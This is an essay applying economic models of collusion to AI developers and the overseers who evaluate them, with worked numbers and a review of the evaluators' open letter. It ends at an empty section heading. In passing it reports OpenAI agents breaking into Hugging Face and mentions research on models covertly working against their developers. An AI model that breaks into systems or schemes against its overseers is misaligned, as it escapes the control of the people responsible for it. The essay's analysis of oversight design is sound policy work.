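# Collusion between AI developers and the overseers who evaluate or regulate them

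## What collusion with an overseer is, and the basic economic model of it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, know more about those models than outsiders do. Some of what they know matters to the public, such as whether a model can break into computer networks on its own or help a novice make a biological weapon. The public cannot easily check this itself, so it relies on overseers, meaning anyone who examines a developer on someone else's behalf and reports what they find. Collusion is a hidden bargain between an overseer and a developer over that report, made at the public's expense. Economists have studied such bargains since the 1980s, mostly in factories, defence procurement and regulated utilities.

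There are three parties. The public, or the legislature acting for it, is the principal, the economists' word for whoever the overseer is supposed to serve. The developer is the party under examination. The overseer between them can be an evaluator, a regulator or a verifier. An evaluator is a non-governmental group, such as the non-profit METR, that tests AI models or reviews a company's safety practices. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information or impose penalties, as the European Commission has over general-purpose AI models. A verifier is a private body that a government licenses to certify developers, called an independent verification organization in legislation. These overseers differ a lot in who picks them and what they can do to a company, but any of them may find something the developer would pay to keep quiet.

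### Collusion, capture, leniency and honest error

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased AI model, and in one test the model breaks into a simulated bank network without help. Yet the published report describes the model's hacking skills as modest.

It could be collusion, in which the evaluator saw the break-in but accepted the developer's offer of two more years of testing work in return for leaving the result out of the report. Economists call such a hidden agreement a side contract. Bribery, with cash and an explicit promise, is the crudest version. A side contract can also be tacit. Nobody proposes anything, but the evaluator has noticed that groups with mild reports get invited back, and the developer keeps inviting them back for that reason.

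An overseer could be captured, meaning that it has a lasting bias towards the company's interests. For example, an evaluator's staff may have worked beside the developer's engineers for years, some of them may hope to join the company, and they may have come to see its view of the risks as natural. A captured overseer may never have made a deal about any particular report.

It could be leniency. The person writing the report may have thought the simulated bank was too easy a target, or wanted to avoid a quarrel, and given the developer the benefit of the doubt. The developer gave nothing in return, and neither side expected it to. It could also be an honest error, if the break-in happened in a run whose logs nobody read.

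All of these look the same from outside because each produces a report milder than the facts. A mild report is therefore not evidence of collusion without some sign of an exchange. The remedies also differ, since better test logs do nothing about a side contract, and rewarding evaluators for reporting bad news does little if they never saw the break-in.

### What can serve as payment

Side contracts rarely involve cash. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a standard reference on regulatory capture published as a journal article in 1991, Laffont and Tirole (1988) list the ways an American industry can influence the agency that regulates it. They write that monetary bribes are possible but uncommon, and that hopes of a later job with the regulated firms or their lawyers are more pervasive. They quote a former assistant secretary of defence, who observed that an officer too strict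 with contractors might be damaging his own second career. Their list also includes personal relationships and the agency's wish for a quiet life, which an industry can satisfy by not criticising the agency in public. A company can also use campaign contributions and votes to influence elected officials who have power over the agency.

An AI developer can offer an evaluator fees, the prospect of more contracts, and jobs. It can also offer things that few other companies can: early access to an unreleased AI model, deeper access than other evaluators get, or compute credits, which give free use of its models and servers. If the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, permission to publish is also valuable, particularly to researchers whose careers depend on publications. All of these have ordinary uses, and an evaluator can hardly work without some of them. They become rewards for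 collusion only when they depend on what the report says. Which of them a given evaluator can receive depends on its contract.

These are possibilities, not accusations. The economists' cases come from settings such as defence procurement and patent offices, and the works that set out the economic models below document no payment for a favourable evaluation of an AI model.

### Tirole's three-tier model

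Most later work starts from a model by the French economist Jean Tirole in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, revised 1986). The model covers any organisation with a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent at the bottom who does the productive work. Tirole's examples include a government, its defence department and a contractor; an investor, an auditor and a company up for sale; and the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a doctoral student. In the AI case, the overseer is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

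His main example is a workshop. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample, roughly estimates how many parts are faulty, and reports a number to the owner.

If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage no higher than he could earn elsewhere. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can use the reports to cut the worker's pay when faults are frequent, which makes the worker careful.

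Now suppose the worker and the engineer can make payments to each other that the owner cannot see. Each fault in the report costs the worker money and brings the engineer nothing, so leaving it out creates a gain that they can split. Changing the engineer's pay does not solve this. If the pair's combined pay falls as reported faults rise, they have a reason to report fewer, and if it rises, they are rewarded for making faulty parts. Tirole concludes that the owner learns nothing, whatever the pay, and would do better not to hire an engineer.

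This is an extreme case, as Tirole himself points out, because it depends on the owner never seeing anything else that correlates with quality. If a later outcome reveals the faults, the owner can make the engineer's pay depend on that outcome. For AI models, incidents after release would be one such outcome, though for the gravest dangers they'd come too late to be much use. Even so, a flat fee, which looks like the natural contract for a neutral overseer, works well only when hidden payments are impossible. Otherwise the overseer loses nothing by staying silent, so even a small favour is enough to keep them quiet.

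The 1986 version changes what the overseer can do with the evidence. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010) restates its set-up. The agent produces a profit x = θ + e, where θ is productivity (high or low) and e is effort. The agent knows θ, while the supervisor either observes θ or observes nothing. A supervisor who has observed θ can prove it to the principal or claim to have seen nothing, but one who has seen nothing can only say so. There are four possible situations, since productivity is high or low and the supervisor either knows it or doesn't.

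Put in terms of AI, and with the side contract placed where Laffont and Tirole put it in their later model, the moves go like this:

1. The developer learns the truth about its AI model. The overseer runs tests, and finds evidence of danger or finds none.
2. The principal, who knows neither, announces a scheme: what it will pay the overseer for each possible report, and how it will treat the developer in each case. (In the 1986 version the principal announces the scheme before anyone learns anything.)
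3. The overseer and the developer may agree on a side contract, in which the developer promises something in return for silence.
4. The overseer presents the evidence, or reports that it found nothing.
5. The principal acts on the report and pays what it promised. The developer pays what it promised too, if there was a deal.

The principal knows this order of moves and the odds at each step, but it cannot see whether evidence turned up or whether the overseer and the developer made a deal. The developer pays only to hide bad news, so it has no reason to pay the overseer if the tests found nothing.

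Wu claims that Tirole's model contains a mistake, but the model seems fine on this point. When the supervisor has seen nothing, the principal cannot tell a productive agent from an unproductive one, so Wu argues that it makes no sense to pay them different wages. But the principal still sees the profit, so it can offer a higher wage for a high profit than for a low one. It then has to make sure that the productive agent doesn't prefer to slack off, deliver the low profit and take the lower wage, which is the condition Wu objects to.

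### The price of silence, with numbers

The reward needed to make an overseer report depends on how effectively the developer can pay it not to. Laffont and Tirole assume that giving a regulator a benefit worth $1 costs the firm 1 + λ_f dollars, where λ_f is positive and represents the friction on side payments. This friction comes partly from legal risk and partly from the use of favours in kind, which most officials value less than cash. An official who cares about public service will discount the favour further. Each dollar the firm spends is therefore worth k = 1/(1 + λ_f) dollars to the regulator. If λ_f is 1, then k is 0.5, and half of every side payment is lost.

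Here is an example with round numbers, made up for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | what the developer gains if damaging evidence stays hidden | 100 |
| k | what one unit of side payment is worth to the overseer | 0.5 |
| w | the overseer's reward for reporting the evidence | to be chosen |
| q | probability that the AI model is dangerous | 0.2 |
| p | probability that the overseer finds evidence, if it is dangerous | 0.5 |

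The developer will spend at most 100 on silence, because that is all silence is worth to it. Those 100 units are worth 50 to the overseer. Suppose the principal offers w = 30. Then a side payment of 60 matches the reward, and any payment between 60 and 100 leaves both of them better off than an honest report. They will find a deal. Suppose instead that w = 51. The developer would now have to spend 102 to match it, and it would rather take the bad report. The reward deters collusion only if

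w > kG = 50.

Laffont and Tirole derive the same condition in general form. The income a regulator loses by hiding its evidence, multiplied by 1 + λ_f, must be at least as large as the firm's stake in keeping that evidence hidden.

The principal pays this reward only when the AI model is dangerous and the overseer finds the evidence, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected cost is therefore 0.1 × 50 = 5 per evaluation (strictly, slightly more). Without the reward, all the evidence stays hidden, so paying is worthwhile if hiding it does the public more than 50 units of harm on average.

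Even 5 arguably overstates the cost to society, since the money goes to the overseer. Laffont and Tirole take this view, counting the regulator's income as part of social welfare. They treat only the economic damage from taxes as a loss, and put it at about 0.3 per dollar raised in the United States. By that accounting, the loss in the example is 1.5.

The public bears this cost even though nobody takes a bribe. *The hidden impact of corruption* uses the term "hidden corruption" for situations in which the threat of corruption alone makes contracts worse, although the parties prevent the corruption itself. Collusion can therefore shape how the whole oversight system works even when there are no scandals on record.

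Assuming that k is below 1 seems reasonable for cash. I'm not sure it holds for access, and the examples in the literature don't settle the question.

A developer gives up little by granting early access to an AI model, but that access may be worth a great deal to an evaluator whose purpose is to study such models. In that case k is above 1. If k = 2, the reward would have to exceed 200, provided the developer has that much access to give.

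The developer can also pay the overseer before the overseer has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes the usual deal, in which the supervisor misreports a finding, from one in which the supervisor agrees to stop looking. It shows that the principal can ignore the second kind of deal if supervision is likely to turn up information with little effort. In the example, if looking takes no effort, a reward w just above 50 deters both deals. If looking takes 1 unit of effort, the expected reward of 0.1 × w has to cover that unit as well as the expected bribe of 5, so w has to exceed 60. If looking takes 5 units, w has to exceed 100.

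### Making silence worth less

A bigger reward is one answer. Laffont and Tirole put more weight on another, which is to shrink G.

In their model, a monopoly whose costs may be low or high takes the developer's role. A low-cost firm would like Congress to think its costs are high, because it could then match a high-cost firm's results with less effort and keep the difference. Its stake in the regulator's silence is therefore ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ), where e is the effort Congress asks of a high-cost firm, ψ is the burden of that effort and Δβ is the cost gap between the two kinds of firm. The more effort Congress asks of high-cost firms, the more a low-cost firm gains by posing as one. For example, if ψ(e) = e²/2 and the cost gap is 1, the stake is 2.5 when Congress asks for an effort of 3. When Congress asks for 2, the stake falls to 1.5, and the reward that keeps the regulator honest falls in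 the same proportion.

To guard against collusion, Congress therefore asks high-cost firms to make less effort to cut costs, which lowers output and raises prices. The low-cost firm's power to corrupt the regulator also hurts the firm itself, because it earns less profit than it would if collusion were impossible.

In the AI example, lowering G from 100 to 60 would cut the reward from 50 to 30 and its expected cost from 5 to 3. A rule that responds to a bad finding with extra safeguards and a short delay, instead of banning the release, might do that. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much protection the public gives up, which the model can't measure for AI.

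Interest groups other than the firm can also gain when the regulator hides information. Laffont and Tirole add a group of environmentalists who want less output, and who would therefore pay the regulator to hide proof that the firm's costs are high. Without that proof, Congress keeps a high-cost firm's output down so that a low-cost firm has less to gain from posing as one, whereas the proof lets Congress ask for more effort and more output. In this model, pressure from the environmentalists adds to pressure from the firm, because both benefit when Congress knows less, and Congress has to pay the regulator to reveal proof of either high or low costs. Consumers, who want high output, have no such influence, since hiding information never helps them. The result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down.

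### Why the principal can look only at collusion-proof schemes

A scheme is collusion-proof if no side contract leaves both the overseer and the developer better off than honest reporting. Economists usually look for the best scheme only among collusion-proof ones. At first sight, this restriction seems unjustified, since the best scheme overall might allow some bribery.

If the overseer and the party it oversees would undo a scheme with a side contract, the principal can work out in advance what deal they would make, what report would arrive and what each would end up with. It can then write a new scheme that leads to the same decisions and gives each party directly what the deal would have given them. The two then have nothing left to bargain about, and the principal is no worse off. It may even be better off if friction would have used up part of the side payment. In the example, a reward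 of 30 buys only silence, which the public could have had without hiring an overseer.

Laffont and Tirole note that this argument can fail when private groups can raise money more cheaply than the state, because the principal might then prefer to let bribes pay part of the regulator's income. It can also fail when some evidence is impossible to hide. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) study an expert who checks whether a new product is safe and can conceal the evidence only some of the time. The principal can't tell whether an expert who reports evidence could have concealed it, so a bonus for reporting also goes to experts who had no choice. If public money is costly enough, the principal does better to save the bonus and tolerate some capture. In their numerical illustration, this happens when raising a dollar does at least 74 cents of damage, well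 above the 30 cents that Laffont and Tirole suggest.

### Hard and soft information

Everything so far, apart from Tirole's workshop, depends on hard information, which an overseer can hide but cannot forge. A reproducible log of the AI model breaking into the simulated network is hard information. Much of what evaluators produce is softer. "The safeguards are adequate for release" is a judgement, and an evaluator can slant it without leaving evidence. Rewarding overseers for reporting bad news is also riskier when information is soft, because they could invent bad news to collect the reward.

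*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that soft information has value even when the overseer and the developer can collude, provided that the overseer does not know everything the developer knows.

In this model a supplier has low or high costs, and the overseer gets a hint, "probably low" or "probably high". If the overseer reports "probably low", the principal orders less from any supplier that claims high costs, so that lying pays less. A low-cost supplier will therefore pay the overseer to report "probably high", because it can then lie and gain the cost gap on each extra unit ordered. The principal responds by paying the overseer the amount of that gain when the report is "probably low" and the supplier turns out to have low costs, and by taking money back if the costs turn out to be high. Suppose the hint is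 right 80% of the time and the bonus is 10. A penalty of 40 in the other 20% of cases makes the overseer's average gain zero. An overseer who doesn't mind risk will then report honestly at no extra cost to the principal, but one who does mind will want compensation for the gamble, which the principal has to pay.

The overseer has to propose a deal before knowing the supplier's costs, which makes it harder for the two to agree to report "probably high" and avoid the penalty. Changing the report for a high-cost supplier makes it more attractive for a low-cost supplier to pose as high-cost, so the overseer would have to leave the low-cost supplier a larger share.

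An overseer who knows the supplier's costs exactly is therefore useless to the principal, because the overseer and supplier can then act as one. An overseer whose hints carry no information is also useless, so the best accuracy lies somewhere in between. This result applies only to soft judgements. With hard evidence, a better-informed overseer is more useful, which is a reason to prefer evaluations that leave reproducible records.

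In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort argue that the friction on side payments depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's dislike of risk. So the example simplifies by holding k at 0.5 while G changes.

### Mission, reputation, liability and repeated dealings

The overseer in the example cares only about money and meets the developer once. Real overseers are not like that, and some of the differences are easy to add. Let m be what it costs the overseer, in its own eyes, to betray its mission. Let d be the chance that the suppression comes to light, and F what the overseer then loses in lawsuits, fines and reputation. Collusion fails if

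w + m + dF > kG.

With m = 20, d = 0.1 and F = 100, the reward only needs to exceed 20, and its expected cost falls from 5 to 2. Laffont and Tirole already include some of these deterrents in the friction, so they should not be counted twice. If nobody pays the evaluator for reporting bad news, w is zero, and conscience and the fear of exposure have to outweigh the whole 50. Developer liability lowers G, because a company that expects to pay for the damage later gains less by hiding the evidence now. Economists have also proposed splitting oversight between separate regulators.

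Repeated dealings are harder to add to the models above because they change which side contracts are possible. Those models treat the side contract as binding, but no court would enforce one, so something else has to make the developer keep its word after the report is out. Tirole thought that long relationships do this, and saw this as a reason why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts.

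De Chiara and Schwarz model a company that meets a new expert in every period, and they find that jobs can secure leniency where bribes fail. Because bribes are secret, the next expert cannot see whether the company paid the last one. The company therefore loses nothing by breaking its promise, and experts who understand this won't take the risk. But when a lenient expert moves to a well-paid post at the company, later experts can see that leniency is rewarded without being told. The company can always claim that it hired the person for their skills, and this may be true.

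The same reasoning limits how much a company can promise. In the paper's numerical example, hiding the evidence is worth 20 to the company. If the company values next period's money at 90% of today's, the paper's formula gives a maximum credible salary premium of about 2.8. The premium is this low partly because the company can't see what the expert found, so it has to pay after every clean report, including the honest ones. The company's only reason to keep paying is also the profit from future silence. A bonus of about 2.3 is then enough to deter capture, whereas deterring it under a binding side contract would take about 19.5. So the one-shot model probably overstates the bonus needed to keep the expert honest when the deal depends on reputation alone. An AI developer that sees an evaluator's findings before publication could target its rewards better and so promise more.

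The evidence on whether the prospect of a later job makes overseers lenient is mixed. De Chiara and Schwarz cite Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that American patent examiners grant more patents to the law firms that later hire them, and that those patents receive fewer citations, which suggests a lower standard. They also cite DeHaan and colleagues, who found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms had, if anything, been slightly tougher in enforcement, since overseers can also attract employers by doing their work well.

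De Chiara and Schwarz therefore would not ban such moves altogether. They propose barring only experts who reported nothing, so that those who reported problems can still join the industry. But they note that a company that can hire only experts who found something wrong has a reason to invest less in safety, so that there is something to find. This drawback matters for AI because the developer decides how much safety work to do.

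## The case that overseers with different interests deter collusion

An overseer who alone holds damaging evidence about a developer can sell their silence, but that silence is worthless to the developer if a second overseer reveals the same evidence. Economists have based several arguments for divided oversight on this idea, and most of them hold even if every overseer would take a bribe. The arguments depend on overseers differing in what they know, what they want or when they look.

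### Buying two overseers instead of one

In the earlier example, hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the developer, half of every side payment is lost to friction, and a single overseer reports only if the reward w exceeds 50. Suppose instead that two overseers run the same tests and find the same evidence, and that the principal pays w to whichever reports first. An overseer who expects the other to stay silent can collect the full w by reporting, so the developer has to pay each overseer enough to leave them with w after friction. That costs 2w per overseer, or 4w in total. Once 4w exceeds 100, the developer would rather take the bad report, so any w above 25 deters collusion.

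The principal still pays only one reward, and the expected cost falls from 5 to 2.5 per evaluation. The saving comes entirely from the race, because paying 25 to each of the two overseers would bring the total back to 50. With n overseers, the threshold is 50/n.

This only works if both overseers have the evidence. If one of them missed it, the developer only has to buy off the other, and the threshold goes back to 50. The race also gives each overseer less reason to search thoroughly. If each wins half the time and a thorough search takes 5 units of effort, w has to reach 100 to cover that effort, compared with 50 for an overseer working alone.

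So far both overseers have wanted the same things, but the argument is stronger when they want different things. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." If access is worth twice as much to such an evaluator as the developer gives up by granting it, the threshold for a single overseer is still 200.

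Adding a second evaluator that values access as much as the first lowers the threshold to 100. If the second overseer instead has no use for access, and the developer can only compensate it in ways that waste half the value, the threshold falls to 40, because matching that reward takes 20 units for the evaluator and 80 for the other overseer. If the developer can't compensate the second overseer at all, evidence that both hold will come out without any reward.

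### Two regulators who each know half

The best-known model of divided oversight, in Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), splits one regulator's tasks and information between two, both of whom would collude if it paid. Each monitors the firm in its own way, so they don't need to have the same evidence, and neither knows what the other has learned. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) describes this arrangement as "Chinese walls" between regulators, which make each regulator's side deal with the firm less efficient. The principal can therefore deter collusion at lower cost, and society is better off.

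An example with made-up numbers shows how ignorance can deter collusion. One overseer tests an AI model for hacking and another tests it for biological weapons. If only one reports a serious problem, the government delays the release, which costs the developer 40. If both do, the government bans the release, which costs the developer 100.

A single overseer who ran both sets of tests and found both problems would know that its silence was worth 100 to the developer, so the principal would have to offer it more than 50. When the tests are split between two overseers, the hacking overseer's silence saves the developer 40 if the biology overseer found nothing, since there is then no delay, and 60 if the biology overseer reports a problem, since a delay then replaces the ban. The hacking overseer doesn't know which is the case, so if it wants to be sure the developer will accept its offer, it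 can't ask for more than 40, which is worth 20 to it. A reward just above 20 per finding is therefore enough, and two findings cost the principal about 40 instead of 50.

Laffont and Martimort claim their result only for what they call safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever it privately knows about itself. In the example, an overseer willing to gamble would ask for 60, which is worth 30 to it. It loses nothing by asking, because if the developer refuses, it reports its finding and collects 20 anyway. Preventing this requires a reward above 30 per finding, or more than 60 for two, and separation then costs more than a single overseer would.

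Whether overseers make only safe offers depends on what happens after a refusal. A developer that receives an improper proposal can expose the person who made it. If the biology overseer finds a problem half the time, a hacking overseer who would lose more than 10 from each refusal will make only safe offers. A small evaluator whose business depends on its reputation could easily lose more than that.

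The numbers also depend on the developer making a separate deal with each overseer. A developer that could approach both together might offer each one 45, which is worth 22.5 to the overseer, and still gain 10.

### A second auditor, and a reward for exposing the first

Having two overseers examine everything is expensive and may be unnecessary. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who rely on auditors to check a manager. An internal auditor costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is costly but never colludes. The shareholders can leave the routine work to the internal auditor and send the external one at random.

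Suppose an evaluator tests every AI model, and a regulator repeats the tests after a third of all clean reports. If the regulator always finds suppressed evidence, the evaluator's silence is worth only about 67 to the developer, because a third of the time the evidence comes out anyway. A payment of 67 is worth about 33 to the evaluator. If the evaluator would lose 100 in fines and reputation when exposed, its expected loss is also about 33, so the principal needs to pay almost no reward.

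Ninety per cent of honest reports in the example are clean, so the regulator repeats the tests in 30% of evaluations. If each repeat costs 10 units, this adds 3 units per evaluation on average, which is less than the 5 units that the reward cost. If each repeat costs 20 units, the average is 6 units and the reward is cheaper.

Kofman and Lawarree also find that maximum deterrence is undesirable, because a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to offer, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. For AI, this means that imposing a loss on a dishonest evaluator is more useful than penalizing the developer more harshly, at least until the principal has dealt with the risk of side payments.

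In a second paper, published in 1996, the two economists dropped the convenient assumption of an incorruptible auditor. The paper models two identical auditors who would both take bribes. The principal sets them against each other with a secret random choice and a reward for exposing collusion. The logic is that of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed.

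Suppose two overseers hold the same evidence. The developer can spend 100 to keep them silent, split equally, but each overseer's 50 is worth only 25 to them. If only one overseer reports the evidence, the principal pays that overseer a bonus of 30 and fines the other 20. If both report, neither gets a bonus. The table gives the first overseer's gain or loss, then the second's.

| | Second overseer reports | Second overseer stays silent |
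|---|---|---|
| First overseer reports | 0, 0 | 30, −20 |
| First overseer stays silent | −20, 30 | 25, 25 |

If the second overseer stays silent, the first earns 30 by reporting and 25 by staying silent too. If the second reports, the first avoids a fine by also reporting. So both report, and the principal never has to pay the bonus. The developer can't keep them both silent by paying one overseer more, because each needs 60 units and it has only 100 to spend. But the scheme fails if the overseers can make a firm agreement with each other, since both prefer the outcome where both stay silent to the one where both report.

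Hiriart and colleagues describe the 1996 model as a yardstick, meaning that the principal uses one auditor's findings to judge the other's. This requires both auditors to see much the same thing, which is a demanding condition in AI evaluation because an honest evaluator may miss what another finds. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may show little about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings. Fines for silence therefore make sense only where logs can prove that the evaluator saw the evidence. Otherwise the fines would punish honest error, and cautious evaluators would protect themselves by reporting every oddity as a danger.

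### Looking before and after an accident

Oversight can also be split by time. Hiriart and colleagues study a firm that can take costly care to make an accident less likely, but nobody directly sees how much care the firm takes. An inspector may check before any accident, and an investigator may check after one.

If the inspector and the later investigator are both honest, the investigation is useless in this model, because the firm has no assets left to seize after an accident. The investigation becomes worthwhile when both are corruptible, because it makes the inspector harder to bribe. A single body doing both jobs can promise silence at both stages and take a steady bribe whatever happens. With separate bodies, the investigator may uncover the payment to the inspector. The firm can therefore pay the inspector only when no investigation succeeds, so each bribe must be larger to be worth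 the same on average.

The result depends entirely on larger bribes being harder to hide. In the paper's notation, a bribe of b is worth k(b) to the inspector, and α is the probability that no later investigation succeeds. If the inspector's silence is worth x to the firm, the principal must offer the inspector a reward of at least k(x) under a single body and at least αk(x/α) under separate ones. The second reward is smaller if each extra unit of bribe is worth less to the inspector than the one before.

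For example, suppose a bribe of b is worth 5√b to the overseer, so that a bribe of 100 is worth 50, as in the original example. If a later investigation would uncover the deal 36% of the time, α is 0.64, and the developer can pay about 156 in the remaining cases for the same average outlay of 100. Each such bribe is worth 62.5 to the overseer, or 40 on average, so the reward needed to deter collusion falls from 50 to 40. If a bribe were always worth half its cost, the average would still be 50, and separation would not lower the reward needed.

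Two further assumptions in the model are that the monitors don't collude with each other and that each expects the other to stay honest. Without the second assumption, the firm may try to bribe the investigator too, and the principal then has to reward both monitors. Separating the monitors is still worthwhile if early inspections are likely enough to find misconduct, because the investigator then rarely has to act. The gain also has to cover the cost of setting up a new agency.

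Their main practical example is Canadian aviation. The Department of Transport used to set safety standards, license airlines and investigate crashes, some of which might have reflected badly on its own standards. Growing concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board for the investigations.

AI oversight has no such division yet. Two METR employees took part in an outside investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR is also one of four groups that OpenAI chose in November to assess its internal models. Neither job shows any sign of collusion, and METR's experience of the incident probably makes it a better assessor. But an evaluator that both tests models and investigates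 incidents may have to reveal its own earlier mistakes.

### Overseers with opposed causes

Each of these schemes assumes that the overseers have looked for evidence, or will look if somebody pays them. In "Advocates" (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask how to get people to look for evidence on both sides of a question. As Aubert and Laffont describe the model in *Multiregulation in developing countries* (2000), an investigator can search for evidence favouring decision A and for evidence favouring decision B. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, or on neither, the government does nothing. The government can reward investigators only according to the decision it takes.

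Suppose an investigator can search for evidence supporting new restrictions on an AI model and for evidence supporting a wider release, and each search succeeds half the time. A single investigator who is rewarded for either decision has a 50% chance of the reward after searching only for evidence supporting restrictions. Doing the other search as well doesn't help, because the chance that exactly one of the two succeeds is also 50%. The investigator will therefore stop after the first search, and will be tempted to hide any inconvenient evidence that turns up later.

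Two investigators with opposed causes don't have this problem. If each is rewarded only when the decision favours its own cause, searching raises its chance of the reward from zero to 25%, even when the other is also searching. Each investigator also has no reason to avoid undermining the other's case. Here the principal gives the overseers different interests, much as a court relies on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

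This argument is more about effort than bribery, but it also bears on collusion. A developer has little to offer an evaluator whose income and standing depend on making the case against release, unless it can replace that income and standing. Aubert and Laffont note that the argument holds only if the two investigators don't collude, and that the loss of coordination may outweigh the gain.

### The researchers' letter

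The call for several overseers has reached AI policy, though mostly for reasons other than bribery. On 18 September 2026 an association of evaluation groups published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The heads of several AI companies had just said that they would embed outside evaluators, which means giving them a place inside the company. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation groups, who have an interest in companies admitting more of them. Jefferson Public Radio later counted more than 200 names. The letter has five terms:

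1. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several evaluation organisations, covering a range of risks, and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff.
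3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and access. Developers should limit confidentiality agreements, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and allow publication after a time-limited check for sensitive material.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should get the access that a developer's own highly privileged employees have, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

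Only the second term corresponds to the economists' models. The letter justifies it by the need for differing viewpoints and expertise, but publishing disagreements would also make it harder for one evaluator to hide a finding that another has made.

The first term, a ban on rewards that depend on findings, rules out bribes, but it also rules out the reward for reporting bad news, which most of the models rely on. In the earlier example, an evaluator who stays silent loses 30 from conscience and a 10% chance of exposure, less than the 50 that a bribe is worth. If a second evaluator would publish the hidden evidence half the time, the loss rises to 70 and the bribe fails.

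That calculation only works if two evaluators could find the same thing. Under the letter's proposal, several organisations would cover different risks, and an expert on biological weapons is unlikely to notice that a colleague has left a break-in out of the hacking report. Some evaluators therefore need to cover the same risks, even if the overlap looks wasteful.

OpenAI's first embedded assessments involve several assessors, but their work may overlap little. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All the initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, but each group has its own focus. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while Goodfire studies what happens inside the models during training.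 Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each group, with very different amounts of time and access. If one group reports less than another, an outsider therefore can't tell whether it saw less or withheld findings.

The developer also chose all four groups. If it can drop a strict evaluator and keep a lenient one, having several may help it shop for a mild report, as bond sellers did with rating agencies before 2008. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the groups' interests differ enough, and argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that billionaire donors and a revolving door of staff tie the Forum's members to the AI industry.

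The White House document that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is less demanding than the letter. NPR quotes its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which mentions only one.

### What more overseers cost

Deterrence alone may not justify the cost of a second round of tests. In the race between two overseers, the principal saved 2.5 units per evaluation, so a second round that costs more than that would not be worth it as a deterrent.

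But a second overseer also finds evidence that the first honestly missed. If each finds evidence of a dangerous model half the time, and their misses are independent, at least one of them finds it 75% of the time. Since 20% of models in the example are dangerous, the second overseer catches a dangerous model that the first would have missed in 5% of evaluations. If each such model would do 200 units of harm, this prevents an average of 10 units per evaluation, four times the saving in rewards. The two gains can't simply be added together, because an overseer who alone found the evidence still needs the full reward of 50.

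Aubert and Laffont give a general version of this trade-off. If a project needs approval from two reviewers, each of whom wrongly approves a bad project with probability p, a bad project gets through with probability p². More good projects also fail, because either reviewer can block them. Requiring both approvals is better when approving a bad project is very harmful and bad projects are common. Wrong approvals do seem very harmful for the most dangerous AI capabilities, but nobody knows whether bad projects are common there.

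Expertise may be scarcer than money. Aubert and Laffont recommend that developing countries centralise regulation while they have few trained regulators, and partly divide the work later. Frontier AI evaluation has a similar shortage, which is a reason to send a second evaluator at random rather than duplicate every test.

More overseers could also mean more bribes. A 1993 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny describes a firm controlled by several officials, each of whom sets a bribe without regard to the others, so the firm pays too much in total. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this model takes the stakes of bribery as given and leaves out what a government could do to reduce them. The danger seems greatest where each overseer can block a release alone and nobody checks its reasons.

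Developers worry more about losing secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI fear embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since every additional team with an employee's access could leak secrets. Information about risk can also overlap with trade secrets, so developers can't simply withhold the secrets and show evaluators the rest. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has drawn up a matrix that compares the kinds of access outside evaluators need with the risks that access brings.

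Laffont and Martimort's version of separation partly addresses the risk of leaks, because each overseer sees only part of the information and has less to leak. For example, a developer could give one group its training data and another its monitoring logs, but neither group could easily notice what the other had left out. Random second audits are another compromise, since the second team needs access only when the principal sends it.

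Some of the protections under discussion would weaken the deterrent. One of Reuters' sources says they include having company employees watch the evaluators work. Those employees could learn what each evaluator has found, and the developer would then know which evaluators it had reason to bribe. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. That would protect secrets, but there are so few qualified groups that it could leave some developers without a second overseer.

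## The case that shared information and common incentives undo the deterrence

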